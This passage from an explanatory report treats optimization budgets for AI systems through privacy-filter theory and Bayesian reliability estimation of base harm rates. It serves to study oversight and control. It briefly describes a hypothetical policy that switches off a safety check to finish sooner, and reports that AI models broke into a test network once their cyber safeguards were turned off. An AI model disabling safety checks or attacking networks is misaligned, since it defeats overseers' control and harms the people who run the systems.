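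- The plan is the set of rules, fixed in advance, for choosing each mechanism in response to what has happened. For an optimizer, these would be the operator's rules for setting each decision's cap.
- The mechanisms are the ones that the rules actually selected during the run, such as the caps that the operator ended up setting.
- The realized interaction also includes every request and output, or for an optimizer every situation and action.

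They classify each filter or odometer by the least information that determines its behaviour, so one that receives the outputs but ignores them still counts as using only the mechanisms.

One of their constructions shows how much the mechanisms can add to the plan. It has a safe mechanism, which reveals nothing about the data, and an unsafe one, which publishes the whole database. The safe mechanism always runs first. Each mechanism also prints a random label that determines which one runs next. The label is "unsafe" one time in 1,000 and "safe" otherwise.

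A filter with access to the mechanisms can halt just before the first unsafe one, so no data leaks, and it allows about a thousand releases on average. A filter with access only to the plan must choose when to stop without checking whether the next mechanism is safe. Its second release already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing all the data, so with δ = 10^-9 it can permit a second release in at most one in a million runs.

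Taylor and colleagues compare filters by the average number of releases after excluding the longest-running fraction δ of cases. Otherwise a filter could score well by running almost forever with probability δ, which the privacy definition permits. By this measure, the filter with access to the mechanisms averages at least 631 releases, and no filter working from the plan can average more than 1.001.

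Basing the filter on the realized interaction instead of the mechanisms can matter as much. In another construction, each release has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1 nat to the loss, a smaller chance of subtracting 1, and otherwise no effect. A filter that uses the realized losses can stop at the first nonzero loss, so it never exceeds a limit of 1 nat. A filter that uses only the mechanisms has to allow for losses that may already have happened. The first filter achieves at least 415 releases and the second at most 1.54.

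The information available to an odometer affects how far its reading exceeds the actual loss. When the losses form a random walk, the excess grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps if the odometer has access only to the mechanisms. If it also has access to the losses, the largest excess averages no more than 2 nats, however long the run. An odometer that uses only the plan can have an excess that grows as the number of steps to the power 1.5. Taylor and colleagues designed these processes to make the gaps large, and they point out that having less information doesn't always increase the excess much.

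The top level is unusually easy to reach when tracking an optimizer. A privacy odometer has to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions, but the operator of an AI system has only one pair of policies and knows which one is acting. The operator can therefore compute the exact total from the logged probabilities, with no δ.

### Stopping rules that use the actual loss

In *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, Taylor and colleagues show that an obvious stopping rule can fail completely, even given an exact total. The rule is to calculate, from the loss so far, the chance that the next step would take it over the limit, and to continue if that chance is at most δ.

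Their counterexample is a mechanism that publishes the data with probability at most δ and otherwise prints a blank. A blank causes no loss, while publication causes infinite loss. As long as the outputs are blank, the loss so far is zero and the next step looks as safe as the last, so the rule always allows another step, and eventually the mechanism publishes the data. If the probability of publishing is one in a million at each step, the chance that it has happened is about 63% after a million steps and 99% after five million. The rule allows a probability of δ at every step, when δ was supposed to cover the whole run. An optimized policy that takes some action one time in a million, where the base never takes it, would pass the same check at every decision.

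Giving the rule more information about future releases doesn't solve the problem. In the later paper, Taylor and colleagues consider deterministic rules that use only the accumulated loss, the current mechanism and a full description of the release rules to come. They prove that no such rule can be valid for every process and also permit at least one release whenever some valid filter would permit arbitrarily many. If an output changes neither the accumulated loss nor the release rules to come, the rule has to make the same decision again, so it either refuses the first release or keeps permitting releases forever. A filter can avoid this by counting steps or making some of its decisions at random.

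Some valid rules use the actual loss. A strict one, which Taylor and colleagues credit to Pan, blocks a step in advance if any of its possible outputs would take the total loss over the limit. The limit then holds on every run, so δ is zero. With Gaussian noise, however, the loss from a single step is unbounded, so the rule blocks every step.

For such cases Taylor and colleagues built a filter that decides one step early whether to stop. Before the current output appears, the filter checks whether the next release would be acceptable after nearly every possible value of that output, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the latest output. The filter also needs a maximum number of releases, because it divides δ across them. In a simulation with Gaussian noise and a maximum of 48 releases, it generally ran longer than three filters that count only shares, although at a few early steps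 it was slightly more likely to have stopped than the best of them.

The strict rule suits an optimizer well if every decision has a cap on its likelihood ratio. The operator lets the system optimize only while every available action would keep the realized total within the limit ε, and after that the system follows the base. No complete run is then more than e^ε times as likely as under the base, so P(harm) ≤ e^ε × p, where p is the probability of harm under the base. This application is an inference from the privacy results, but the proof is short. The environment's factors cancel in each run's likelihood ratio, and summing over the harmful runs gives the bound.

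The strict rule can allow many more optimized decisions than simple addition. For example, the diluted quantilizer's log ratio is always plus or minus 0.1 nats. If optimization may multiply the base harm rate by up to 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the strict rule always allows at least 69 optimized decisions, which is as many as simple addition allows. On average it allows about 1,380, compared with the 186 that the filter permits for a tolerated harm of 1 in 1,000. A plain quantilizer gains nothing, because in its case the strict rule is the same as simple addition.

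### When adaptivity is free

Regehr and colleagues give a general test for rules that track a remaining budget and update it after each step. The updated budget, combined with the amount the step uses, must fit within the previous budget. They call such an updated budget a residue, and a filter whose updated budgets always pass the test a residue filter. The proof works backwards from the last step. If everything that can happen later fits within the residue, then the current step and everything after it fit within the budget the step started with.

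When losses simply add, the test is subtraction, so a step of 2 nats leaves 8 from a budget of 10. The same test can be applied when the budget is an entire distribution of possible losses, but the natural method, exact accounting, can fail there. Regehr and colleagues call a filter free if adaptive choices never push the loss beyond the stated budget. They show that exact accounting is free for every possible budget essentially only when, of any two permitted sequences of steps, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Gaussian mechanisms meet this condition. Steps with a simple cap of ε nats meet it for two rounds but not for three, because two small steps may reveal more than one larger step in one respect and less in another.

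Choosing the residue carefully can recover most of the benefit of exact accounting. Regehr and colleagues measure the budget as the distance between two bell curves of equal width that are as easy to tell apart as the two distributions in question. Earlier filters converted each step into this unit and subtracted it. The new filter instead searches for the largest bell-curve budget that still passes the test. For small steps and large budgets, it permits about 57% more steps on average, which is asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. Neither version needs a separate δ. In the worked example, the earlier version permits 176 decisions at 0.1 nats, and the new one permits at least 176 and at most 276.

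The test also explains why the stopping rule failed on blank outputs. Each step used some of the allowance for failure, but after a blank output the rule continued as if none of it had been used. An operator who restores the budget whenever a decision turns out well makes a similar mistake.

### No refund for a harmless outcome

In this literature, "realized loss" means the realized likelihood ratio, which events after the action cannot change. An operator who reads "loss" as damage could easily conclude that a harmless decision used none of the budget.

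Suppose a system frees disk space by deleting one file in each of ten decisions. The disk holds ten copies of an irreplaceable file, so the file is lost only if every decision deletes a copy. Under the base distribution, each decision has a 1/4 chance of deleting a copy, regardless of earlier decisions, so the chance of losing the file is 1/4^10, or about 1 in a million. The copies are the largest files on the disk and make up exactly the top quarter of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 therefore deletes a copy every time, using 2 bits of optimization per decision.

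With a total budget of 10 bits, the system can quantilize five times and must then follow the base. The chance that the five remaining decisions also delete copies is 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024, which is the most the budget allows.

Now suppose the operator refunds the 2 bits whenever a decision does no harm. The first deletion leaves nine copies, so nothing is lost and the budget returns to 10 bits. The same happens after each of the next eight deletions, until one copy is left and the budget is still full. The tenth decision deletes that copy. The refunds have turned a risk of 1 in 1,024 into a certainty, although no single decision went over its cap. Harmless outcomes may be evidence about p, but they don't reduce the number of bits already spent.

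The operator can, however, carry unspent budget forward. Suppose the operator sets aside 1 bit for each of the ten decisions, and the system follows the base for the first three. Following the base uses no bits, so the operator can make those 3 bits available for later decisions, and the total is still at most 10 bits. The operator has to establish from the logged probabilities that the bits were unspent, because a decision that looks cautious may still have used its full share.

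The strict rule allows one kind of credit. Suppose the base policy deletes a copy with probability 1/4 and some other file with probability 3/4, while the optimized policy does each with probability 1/2. Deleting a copy adds 1 bit to the realized total. Deleting another file subtracts 0.58 bits, because the optimized policy was less likely to do that than the base was. The system may use those bits later. The credit would be the same even if the other file turned out to be irreplaceable.

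## How should the estimated base harm rate move after clean runs and after incidents?

A harmless outcome doesn't restore any of the bits already used, but it is evidence about the base harm rate, p, and therefore about the size of the budget, log₂(h/p). Bayesian updating is the standard way to estimate p from a count of runs and incidents. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in specifying what the operator believed before the first run and establishing whether the runs came from the base distribution.

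### From counts to bits

Suppose the base policy does the same kind of task many times, every run has the same unknown probability p of causing harm, and no run affects another. The operator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before any runs. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) for two positive numbers α and β. After k harmful runs out of n, Bayes' theorem gives another Beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n − k in place of β. Its mean is

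estimate of p = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

so the prior acts like an earlier record of α harmful runs and β harmless ones. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally plausible.

Let the tolerated harm, h, be 1 in 100. With a uniform prior, 10,000 clean runs give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Optimization can then multiply the risk by about 100 before it reaches h, which is a budget of 6.6 bits. After 100,000 clean runs, the budget is about 10 bits. Doubling the number of clean runs at most halves the estimate, so it adds at most one bit. A budget of 20 bits would take about 105 million clean runs, and some harms are too rare for us to learn much about them from any feasible record.

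The mean is the right figure for the chance of harm in the next run, averaged over the operator's uncertainty about p. But the true rate may well be higher than the mean, so an operator who wants to be fairly sure that it stays within the limit can use a 95% upper limit on p instead. After n clean runs this is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would get through n runs without harm less than 5% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car needs to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. The uniform prior gives the same answer to within a mile. After 100,000 clean runs, the upper limit allows 8.4 bits, compared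 with 10 for the mean.

### What one incident costs

If one of the 100,000 runs causes harm, the mean doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, and a budget based on the mean falls by one bit. The upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a budget based on that limit falls by two-thirds of a bit. With the mean, another 100,000 clean runs restore the lost bit. Each later incident lowers the budget by less than the first did, and seven incidents in total lower it by three bits.

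A mild reaction to the incident is defensible, though many people would expect a stronger one. The 100,000 clean runs never showed that the rate was far below 1 in 100,000, so an incident at roughly that rate is not very surprising, and the budget already allowed for it. An operator who feels that everything has changed was probably more confident before the incident than the record justified.

However, the count leaves out most of what an operator learns from an incident. An investigation may find that a certain kind of request triggers the same harm nearly every time, so that no budget makes such requests safe. Or the harm may take a form that nobody had considered, which is a reason to doubt the model of one constant rate. The one-bit response is right when the operator knows only that an incident happened, but operators should usually try to learn more.

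The size of the response also depends on the prior. If the mean is used as the estimate, the first incident lowers the budget by log₂((α + 1)/α) bits, however long the record is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much priors can differ, using three Beta priors that all have a mean of 1 in 10,000. The table converts these priors into budgets for a tolerated harm of 1 in 100.

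| Prior (α, β) | Bits before any runs | Bits after 100,000 clean runs | Bits after one incident in 100,000 runs | Cost of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform) | none | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 20,000 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 10,000 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1, 1,000 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

The prior in the bottom row gives most of its weight to very low rates and a little to much higher ones. Clean runs soon make the higher rates implausible, and the budget rises sharply. An incident then makes the very low rates implausible, and the budget drops again. Across the four rows, the budgets differ by about 4 bits after a clean record but by only 1.2 bits after an incident. The budget therefore depends more on the operator's starting beliefs after a long clean record than after an equally long record with an incident.

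A more extreme prior gives some probability to the system never failing at all. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) assumes the remaining probability is spread in the least favourable way. If an assessor starts with a 50% belief that the system never fails and then sees a clean record, the probability that an equally long stretch will also be clean is at least 83%. With a 90% belief, it is at least 97%. On the same approach, 100,000 clean runs allow 11.8 bits and 14.6 bits respectively, compared with 10 under the uniform prior. A single incident invalidates these figures, because it proves that the rate isn't zero, and in the worst case the rate is then close to one.

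Strigini and Povyakalo had in mind simple safety software that a verifier might prove correct, and few base distributions are like that. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every text, so if some text would cause the harm, the base harm rate is above zero. An operator could justify believing the rate is zero only if something outside the model made the harmful action impossible.

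### Conservative Bayesian inference

The same clean record can yield almost any budget from 9 to 14 bits, depending on the prior an operator chooses, and the operator has little basis for that choice. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick, frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on the failure rates of highly reliable systems.

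Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and then uses whichever prior is least favourable to the claim among all those that fit the stated beliefs. Zhao and colleagues give this example for a self-driving car:

1. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. The grounds might be a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified separately. The assessor has no view on how the other 10% is distributed.
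2. The assessor wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car is no worse than human drivers.
3. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1.09 per 10 billion, because any lower rate would make clean miles more likely and so help the claim. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, a clean record does the least to rule out that one.
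4. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies them by a factor very slightly above one, and after n clean miles they are 9 × e^(n × 0.0000000108) to 1.
5. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives 69 million miles.

An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the same goal needs 476 million miles. The classical calculation's 275 million lies in between, so the conservative method sometimes requires less evidence than the classical one. It counts only the prior knowledge that the assessor has stated and can be challenged on. No number of clean miles can support a claim of a rate below 1.09 per 10 billion, because the assessor expressed no belief about how the probability is distributed below that point.

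The same calculation can set an optimization budget. Suppose there have been 100,000 clean runs and the tolerated harm is 1 in 100. If the operator was 90% confident beforehand that the base harm rate p is at most 1 in 10 million, the 95% upper limit on p allows 10.4 bits. If the operator was only 10% confident, it allows 7.6 bits.

The least favourable prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. This matters for budgets because estimating the mean of p and finding an upper limit on p are different questions. For the operator with 90% confidence, the worst-case mean after 100,000 clean runs is about 1 in 2 million, which would allow 14.3 bits. But the prior that produces this figure still leaves a 4% chance that p is about 1 in 95,000, in which case 14.3 bits would allow harm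 in 21% of runs. The average chance of harm meets the operator's limit only because the actual chance is probably far below it. An operator who will use one budget for thousands of runs has good reason to base it on the upper limit on p, which allows 10.4 bits.

### Conservative inference after a failure

The assessor's stated prior beliefs matter even more when the record includes failures. To claim a fatality rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles in total. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The assessor also had to state a floor, the lowest rate that current technology could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues set at one fatality per million billion miles. After a fatality, the least favourable prior puts that 90% probability at the floor.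 A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the fatality is strong evidence that the car misses the goal. The required mileage therefore depends on the value chosen for the floor, which hardly anyone could check.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the general case for any number of failures. They found that if an assessor states beliefs about only two ranges of the failure rate, a single failure reduces the worst-case reliability to zero, however many successes there are. With three ranges, the worst-case reliability can recover. In their example, they calculate how many demands a safety system must face before there is a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. The conservative assessor gives three ranges of the failure rate (up to 1 in a million,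 from there to 1 in 10,000, and above) the same probabilities as the uniform prior does, and specifies nothing else.

| Failures so far | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

So the innocent-looking shape of the uniform prior was doing the work of about 40,000 clean demands.

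Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Suppose the system fails on its 1,000th demand. Under the uniform prior, an assessor who restarts the count asks for 4,602 more demands, while one who keeps the record asks for 8,229. The restarted count is lower because it leaves out the failure as well as the clean runs, and the failure raises the number of demands needed by more than the clean runs reduce it.

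### When more clean runs lower confidence

All of these results assume that runs are independent, so that each clean run is fresh evidence. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption. Their model includes both the failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. When that probability is high, failures come in clusters separated by long clean stretches. In the extreme case, the system either fails every time or never fails during the test, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the test.

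Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000, and gives a 5% probability to clustering. By Salako and Zhao's method, the worst-case confidence in the claim rises to a peak of about 90% after roughly 36,000 clean runs, then falls to 85% after 100,000, 43% after 300,000 and below 0.1% after a million.

Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million independent runs. If it never fails, it becomes hard to believe that the runs were independent. Clustering is the only other explanation the assessor has allowed for, so its probability rises from 5% to nearly 100%. In practice, a long stretch without harm might mean that the tasks were too easy, or that whoever checks the results is missing the failures. Either could easily happen with a deployed AI system, because users may send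 similar requests for months and monitors may not recognize a subtle harm.

This collapse in confidence is a worst case, and a different prior belief removes it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor who thinks the system may be entirely free of faults never loses confidence as clean runs accumulate. With a 70% belief in that and a 5% doubt about clustering, confidence levels off at about 93%. The paper also finds that a record with a few failures can eventually give more confidence than a clean one, because an isolated failure followed immediately by successes is evidence that failures don't always cluster. An operator can get similar reassurance without an incident by checking whether the monitoring catches harms that testers have planted. Without such a check, the last 900,000 runs of a clean million may add very little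 confidence.

Records can also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log contains no failures, the assessor loses nothing by not recording types. But if one failure follows a very long clean record, an assessor who knows its type may need about a thousand times as many further clean runs to regain the lost confidence as one who knows only that something failed. If the assessor's beliefs allow that one type never happens, no number of clean runs is enough. Leaving out failure types thus makes the system look better. The paper's remedy is to do the calculation for every possible breakdown of the failures by type and keep the worst result.

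Interventions cause a related problem. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and caution that the answer depends on the simulator. Similarly, if a human reviewer blocks an AI system's action and the run ends harmlessly, an operator estimating what the base would do without the reviewer can't count the run as clean until someone has judged what the action would have led to.

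### Which actions the record covers

The estimate of p applies to runs drawn from the base distribution, but a deployed system mostly produces runs under optimization. The table shows a made-up task and two quantilizers, one that draws from the top tenth of base actions and one that draws from the top thousandth.

| Action, highest score first | Harmful | Base | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
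| Switch off a safety check to finish sooner | Yes | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Use an unusual but sound shortcut | No | 0.0999% | 0.999% | 99.9% |
| Do the task skilfully | No | 9.9% | 99% | 0 |
| Do the task adequately | No | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Make a careless, harmful mistake | Yes | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| **Harm rate** | | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the system runs 10,000 times at 3.3 bits, it has a 90% chance of a clean record. An operator who then treats these runs as samples from the base distribution will put the base harm rate p at 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low. The estimate is too low because careless mistakes cause nearly all the harm under the base distribution, and the quantilizer never makes them.

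The error has two consequences. If the system uses up its budget and falls back to the base, harm becomes about 1,000 times more frequent, although the operator thinks of the base as the safe option. The estimate also allows 6.6 bits, which means drawing from the top 1% of actions. This does little damage with the current scores, but if a new scoring rule rewarded speed and ranked careless mistakes first, the top 1% would consist entirely of careless mistakes, and harm would be certain. The bound of 2^b × p should hold for any scoring rule, but it can't if p was estimated from the actions that one rule ranked highest.

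A clean record under a tight budget is weak evidence that the budget can safely be loosened. At 10 bits, the system switches off the safety check once in 1,000 runs. At 3.3 bits, it does so once in 100,000, so 10,000 runs will probably not include any examples. The record is then clean because the system hardly ever tried the action, and the operator has learned almost nothing about what happens when it does.

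The operator can still use such a record by treating the policy that produced it as the new base. If the scores stay the same, raising the budget from 3.3 to 10 bits makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is now. If the operator estimates the current harm rate at about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean runs, the rate after loosening is at most about 1 in 100, a much weaker bound than the clean record would suggest. The bound fails if retraining leads the system to take actions it currently never takes.

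To learn about the real base, the operator needs some runs that follow it, and a quantilizer diluted with its base provides them. If every action remains at least 0.905 times as likely as under the base, each clean run counts as at least 0.905 of a clean base run. Incidents under optimization give only a lower bound on the base harm rate. For example, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 at 10 bits means that the base rate is at least about 1 in 100 million, and it could be much higher.

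### New models, tools and users

A record also belongs to a particular version of the system, and developers replace models often. Carrying the old record over assumes that the new model is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much assurance that belief provides. Suppose the assessor knows the old system's failure rate exactly and is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the new system fails every time, so its expected failure rate is just over 1 in 100, however good the old system was. If the tolerated harm is 1 in 100, that leaves no budget until the new system has runs of its own.

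Even if a new system is certain to be better than the old one, the old system's distribution of rates shouldn't be used as the prior. Littlewood and colleagues show that doing so would make the results too optimistic after clean tests. The old distribution may include very bad rates that a few clean tests would rule out, but the new system might have a lower rate that still matters and that the same tests would not detect.

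New clean runs lower the estimated harm rate quickly at first. In the driving example, the original car needed 69 million clean miles to support the safety claim. Zhao and colleagues find that an updated version needs another 19 million to support the same claim if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse than the original, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The second figure is higher than the original car's because the original had strong evidence behind its design, while the update is supported only by a comparison with the original.

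Recent AI models give little reason for 99% confidence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a simulated company network that it had built without deliberately planting a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If an assessor had started with a uniform prior, updated it on ten straight failures by Sol, and assumed the next model had the same success rate, they would have given eleven straight successes a probability of about 1 in 700,000.

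This was a test of ability under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test doesn't show how often a deployed model would attack anything. But a clean record from a model that couldn't carry out an attack is no evidence of how often a capable model would. For harms that depend on such an ability, the operator has to restart the count with the new model and can use the old record at most to inform the prior.

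A new tool, such as access to a payment system, allows actions that the old base could never take. The count restarts for harms that involve the tool, but the rest of the record may still apply if the tool doesn't change how the system does everything else. A new scoring rule leaves base runs valid but weakens the evidence from runs made under optimization. If a better monitor catches harms that the old one missed, the operator should recheck the old "clean" runs or stop relying on them.

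When new users change the mix of requests, the operator can recalculate the estimated base rate. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 clean runs involved medical questions, and after a new launch half of all requests do. The operator has only 1,000 clean runs on medical questions, so the estimated harm rate for those is about 1 in 1,000. Averaged over the new mix, the estimated base rate is about 1 in 2,000, and the budget falls from 10 bits to 4.3 without any incident.

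For smaller changes, such as a minor model update, an operator might count each old run as a fraction of a run. Counting it as a tenth of a run lowers the budget by 3.3 bits. No formula gives the fraction, so the operator should choose it before seeing the resulting budget. Releasing the new version in stages lets the operator replace that guess with data from its own runs while few people are exposed to it.

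## What does an incident-free record show about harms too rare to observe?

Suppose an AI system completes 10,000 runs without harm. The probability of such a record is 0.905 if the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, and 0.999 if it is 1 in 10 million. The second rate is a hundred times lower, yet the record is only 1.10 times as likely under it. An operator who thought the two rates equally likely before the first run should now give the lower one a probability of 52.5%.

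| True harm rate | Probability of 10,000 clean runs | Budget if the tolerated harm is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.905 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.990 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.999 | 13.3 bits |

The record practically rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000. It provides almost no evidence about which of the bottom three rows is true, although their budgets differ by up to 6.6 bits. It would take about 297,000 clean runs to move from even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of 1 in 10 million over 1 in 100,000, and about 30 million to do the same for 1 in a billion over 1 in 10 million. For harms this rare, the estimate comes almost entirely from the operator's prior.

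### Aircraft and cars

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Yet 30 years without one would be weak evidence that the fleet met the requirement, because a fleet with ten times that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record.

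Their best-known result concerns a system that has run for a time x without failing. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that the system survives a further time t is

x / (x + t)

When t equals x, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running another year without one. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. Before the test begins, that assessor must essentially already believe that the system meets the requirement.

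The even chance also depends on the system running as before. If the operator responds to the clean year by adding b bits, the failure rate may rise by a factor of up to 2^b, and in that worst case the chance of a second clean year is 1/(1 + 2^b). That is one in three for one extra bit and about one in a thousand for ten.

For self-driving cars, the target of 275 million miles without a fatality comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even then, the record would establish only an upper limit on the fatality rate. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

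When *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compared this target with actual driving, Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, claimed about 20 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the RAND figure. But Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Certified Control* also points out that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them up would leave too few for each, and relies on a separate safety assessment before every release.

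The results for less severe harms are much firmer. Waymo's published percentages imply about 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers on the same streets would have had about 1,024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by IIHS, found a similar reduction, 81%, over about 50 million miles. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, Waymo's percentages imply 3, where human drivers would have had about 58.

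Three events are enough to show a large improvement on the average driver, but too few to settle finer questions. The true rate could plausibly be from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it. A Hunter College research programme and the organization Open Plans concluded in a report that Waymo's rate of death and serious injury is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case.

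### One more bit for every clean year

Suppose an operator, trying to be cautious, loosens a budget by one bit only after each full year without harm. Suppose also that the yearly probability of harm starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises as fast as the bound allows, doubling with each extra bit.

| Year | Bits added so far | Chance of harm in that year | Chance that the record is still clean at the end of it |
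|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.16% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 5.1% | 90% |
| 11 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 12 | 11 | 20% | 64% |
| 13 | 12 | 41% | 38% |
| 14 | 13 | 82% | 7% |

The operator has about a 90% chance of ten incident-free years, and about a 62% chance of harm by the end of year 13. In year 15, the bound no longer rules out a 100% chance of harm.

If 1,000 operators follow this rule independently, about 900 of them will have an incident-free record after ten years. Each of those 900 will have raised the budget nine times, and nearly all could honestly recommend the rule from experience. Over the next four years, about 830 of the original 1,000 will cause the harm.

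The rule seems to work for so long because doubling concentrates the risk in the latest years. Each year carries slightly more risk than all the earlier years put together (512 parts in 10,000 in the tenth year, against 511 in the first nine). So a record of any length covers less than half of the risk that the operator will have taken by the end of the following year. Starting at 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times safer, only delays this pattern by about ten years.

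Harm may not rise as fast as the bound allows. If the extra optimization is harmless and the yearly risk stays at 1 in 10,000, ten clean years have a probability of 99.9%. But ten clean years give the operator little evidence about which case is real, favouring the harmless one by a factor of only 1.11. After 13 clean years the factor is 2.6, which is still modest, and in the bad case the thirteenth year alone carries a 41% risk.

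Bayesian updating supports adding far less than one bit a year to the optimization budget. Each added bit requires at least doubling the total number of clean runs, so an operator with the same number of runs every year would need about a thousand clean years, counting from the first, to justify ten more bits.

### Harm that doesn't reach the record

So far, "clean" has meant that no harm occurred. In practice it means that nobody recorded any, and harm can go unrecorded in several ways.

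Some harm takes years to appear. Suppose that in the example above, each harmful act has visible consequences only five years later. At the end of year 13, the record reflects only what the system did in its first eight years, so it has a 97% chance of being clean. The chance that the system has already committed a harmful act is still 62%. Tightening the budget at that point would prevent further harmful acts but not the delayed consequences of earlier ones.

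Other harm goes undetected. If monitoring catches only one harmful run in ten, the upper limit on the true rate of harm is ten times the limit that a clean record sets on *detected* harm. This reduces the optimization budget that the record can support by 3.3 bits. Even car crashes often go unreported. Waymo cites an official estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises its human benchmark to account for them. Slightly bad advice from an AI system, or a subtle flaw in the code it writes, is presumably much easier to miss. Only a separate check, such as planting known harms, can measure the share that monitors miss.

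An incident may also remove the person who would have reported it, as when a harmed customer leaves or a failed company closes. If any incident would have put an operator out of business, every one of the 1,000 operators still trading after ten years would have a perfect record. Newcomers who studied only those companies would see the rule succeed every time. This is ordinary survivorship bias, and an outsider can correct it by counting the companies that closed.

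Nobody could make that correction after a catastrophe that killed everyone. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow" over the evidence for such events. Anyone who looks back at history will find no catastrophe that would have left nobody to look. Given that an observer exists, the probability of a clean record is therefore 1 at every harm rate. On this argument, the 0.905 and 0.999 at the start both become 1, and the record gives no evidence about the harm rate.

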